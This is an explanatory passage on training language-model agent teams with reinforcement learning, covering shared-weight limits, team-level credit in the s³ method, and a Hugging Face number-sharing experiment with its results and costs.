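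Giving all agents the same weights can rule out good joint policies. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning is a Sequence Modeling Problem* states that this constraint can make the best achievable result exponentially worse. Suppose ten agents receive identical prompts, choose independently between two options, and succeed only if the first five pick one option and the last five pick the other. With shared weights, they all have the same probability of picking each option. Their best strategy is then to choose evenly at random, which succeeds on average twice in 1,024 attempts. Giving each agent a name or a role in its prompt removes this restriction, since the same model can then respond differently to each prompt.

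Sharing weights spreads errors in credit to every role and doesn't make the credit more accurate. If the coder's program is right and the tester's tests are wrong, role-specific credit would train the shared model towards good code and, separately, away from bad tests.

This problem is less serious when all the agents do the same job. *s³* (Jha, Faria and colleagues, 2026) trains swarms of identical agents that decide for themselves when to send and read messages. Eight teams attempt each problem, and every token gets its team's normalised advantage. Jha and colleagues say that comparing teams replaces credit for individual agents, because training reinforces behaviour that is more common in successful teams, while behaviour common to all the teams cancels out. The same averaging makes MAGRPO right in the long run, but here every agent's experience also trains the same behaviour.

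### A small experiment that others can repeat

Hugging Face's tutorial *Swarms, Flocks, Gangs* (2026) makes this method accessible to small research groups. Four agents share the weights of Qwen3-0.6B, and all four learn. Each receives a private number from 1 to 99, and the team has to list all four numbers in order. The agents can communicate only through messages, and the team succeeds if any of them submits the correct list.

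A failed attempt earns 0. A successful one earns

$$R=1-0.25\times\frac{\text{tokens the team generated}}{\text{tokens it was allowed}}$$

so a team that uses half its allowance gets 0.875. Messages earn nothing in themselves. 智东西's *Hugging Face工程师新研究* (2026), an account from a Chinese technology outlet, gives the results of the main run, which made 75 updates with 256 team attempts in each.

| Average per team attempt | First five updates | Last five updates |
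|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 6.56% | 82.34% |
| Tokens generated | 12,827 | 8,026 |
| Messages sent | 3.48 | 6.28 |
| Messages sent to the whole team | 2.38 | 5.73 |

The trained team also solved 26 of 32 new problems, or 81%, with a standard error of about 7 points. It had learned to share its numbers more often and write less overall. Only 18% of teams had each agent broadcast exactly once, up from 4%.

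At first, only 37.5% of groups of eight attempts contained a success, and the rest gave no learning signal. Later, when all eight attempts in a group succeeded, their advantages depended only on differences in token use. Jha and colleagues' version of GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so even small differences produce full-sized updates, which would help explain why the teams became more concise.

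The main run used eight H200 graphics processors. The tutorial's smaller version needs two H200s for about five hours and costs roughly $50, although its lead author, Ben Burtenshaw, said on social media that it cost about $20. According to 智东西, a similar run of 50 updates on two H100s reached 60.9% on separate test problems.

Jha and colleagues' own experiments give better evidence that the shared reward matters. They compared their swarms with solo agents, with swarms that could not send messages, and with swarms in which each agent earned a reward only for its own success, all with matched budgets. With twice as many agents as in training, the swarms trained on the shared reward solved over 25 times as many number-sharing problems as the strongest alternative. An agent with an individual reward gains nothing directly from sending its number to others, and the message uses tokens.

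None of these controls credits each agent for its own contribution to the shared reward, so the experiments don't show how much faster agents would learn with such credit. If one agent submits the correct list and the other three submit wrong ones, the team still succeeds, and training can reinforce the wrong answers along with the correct one.
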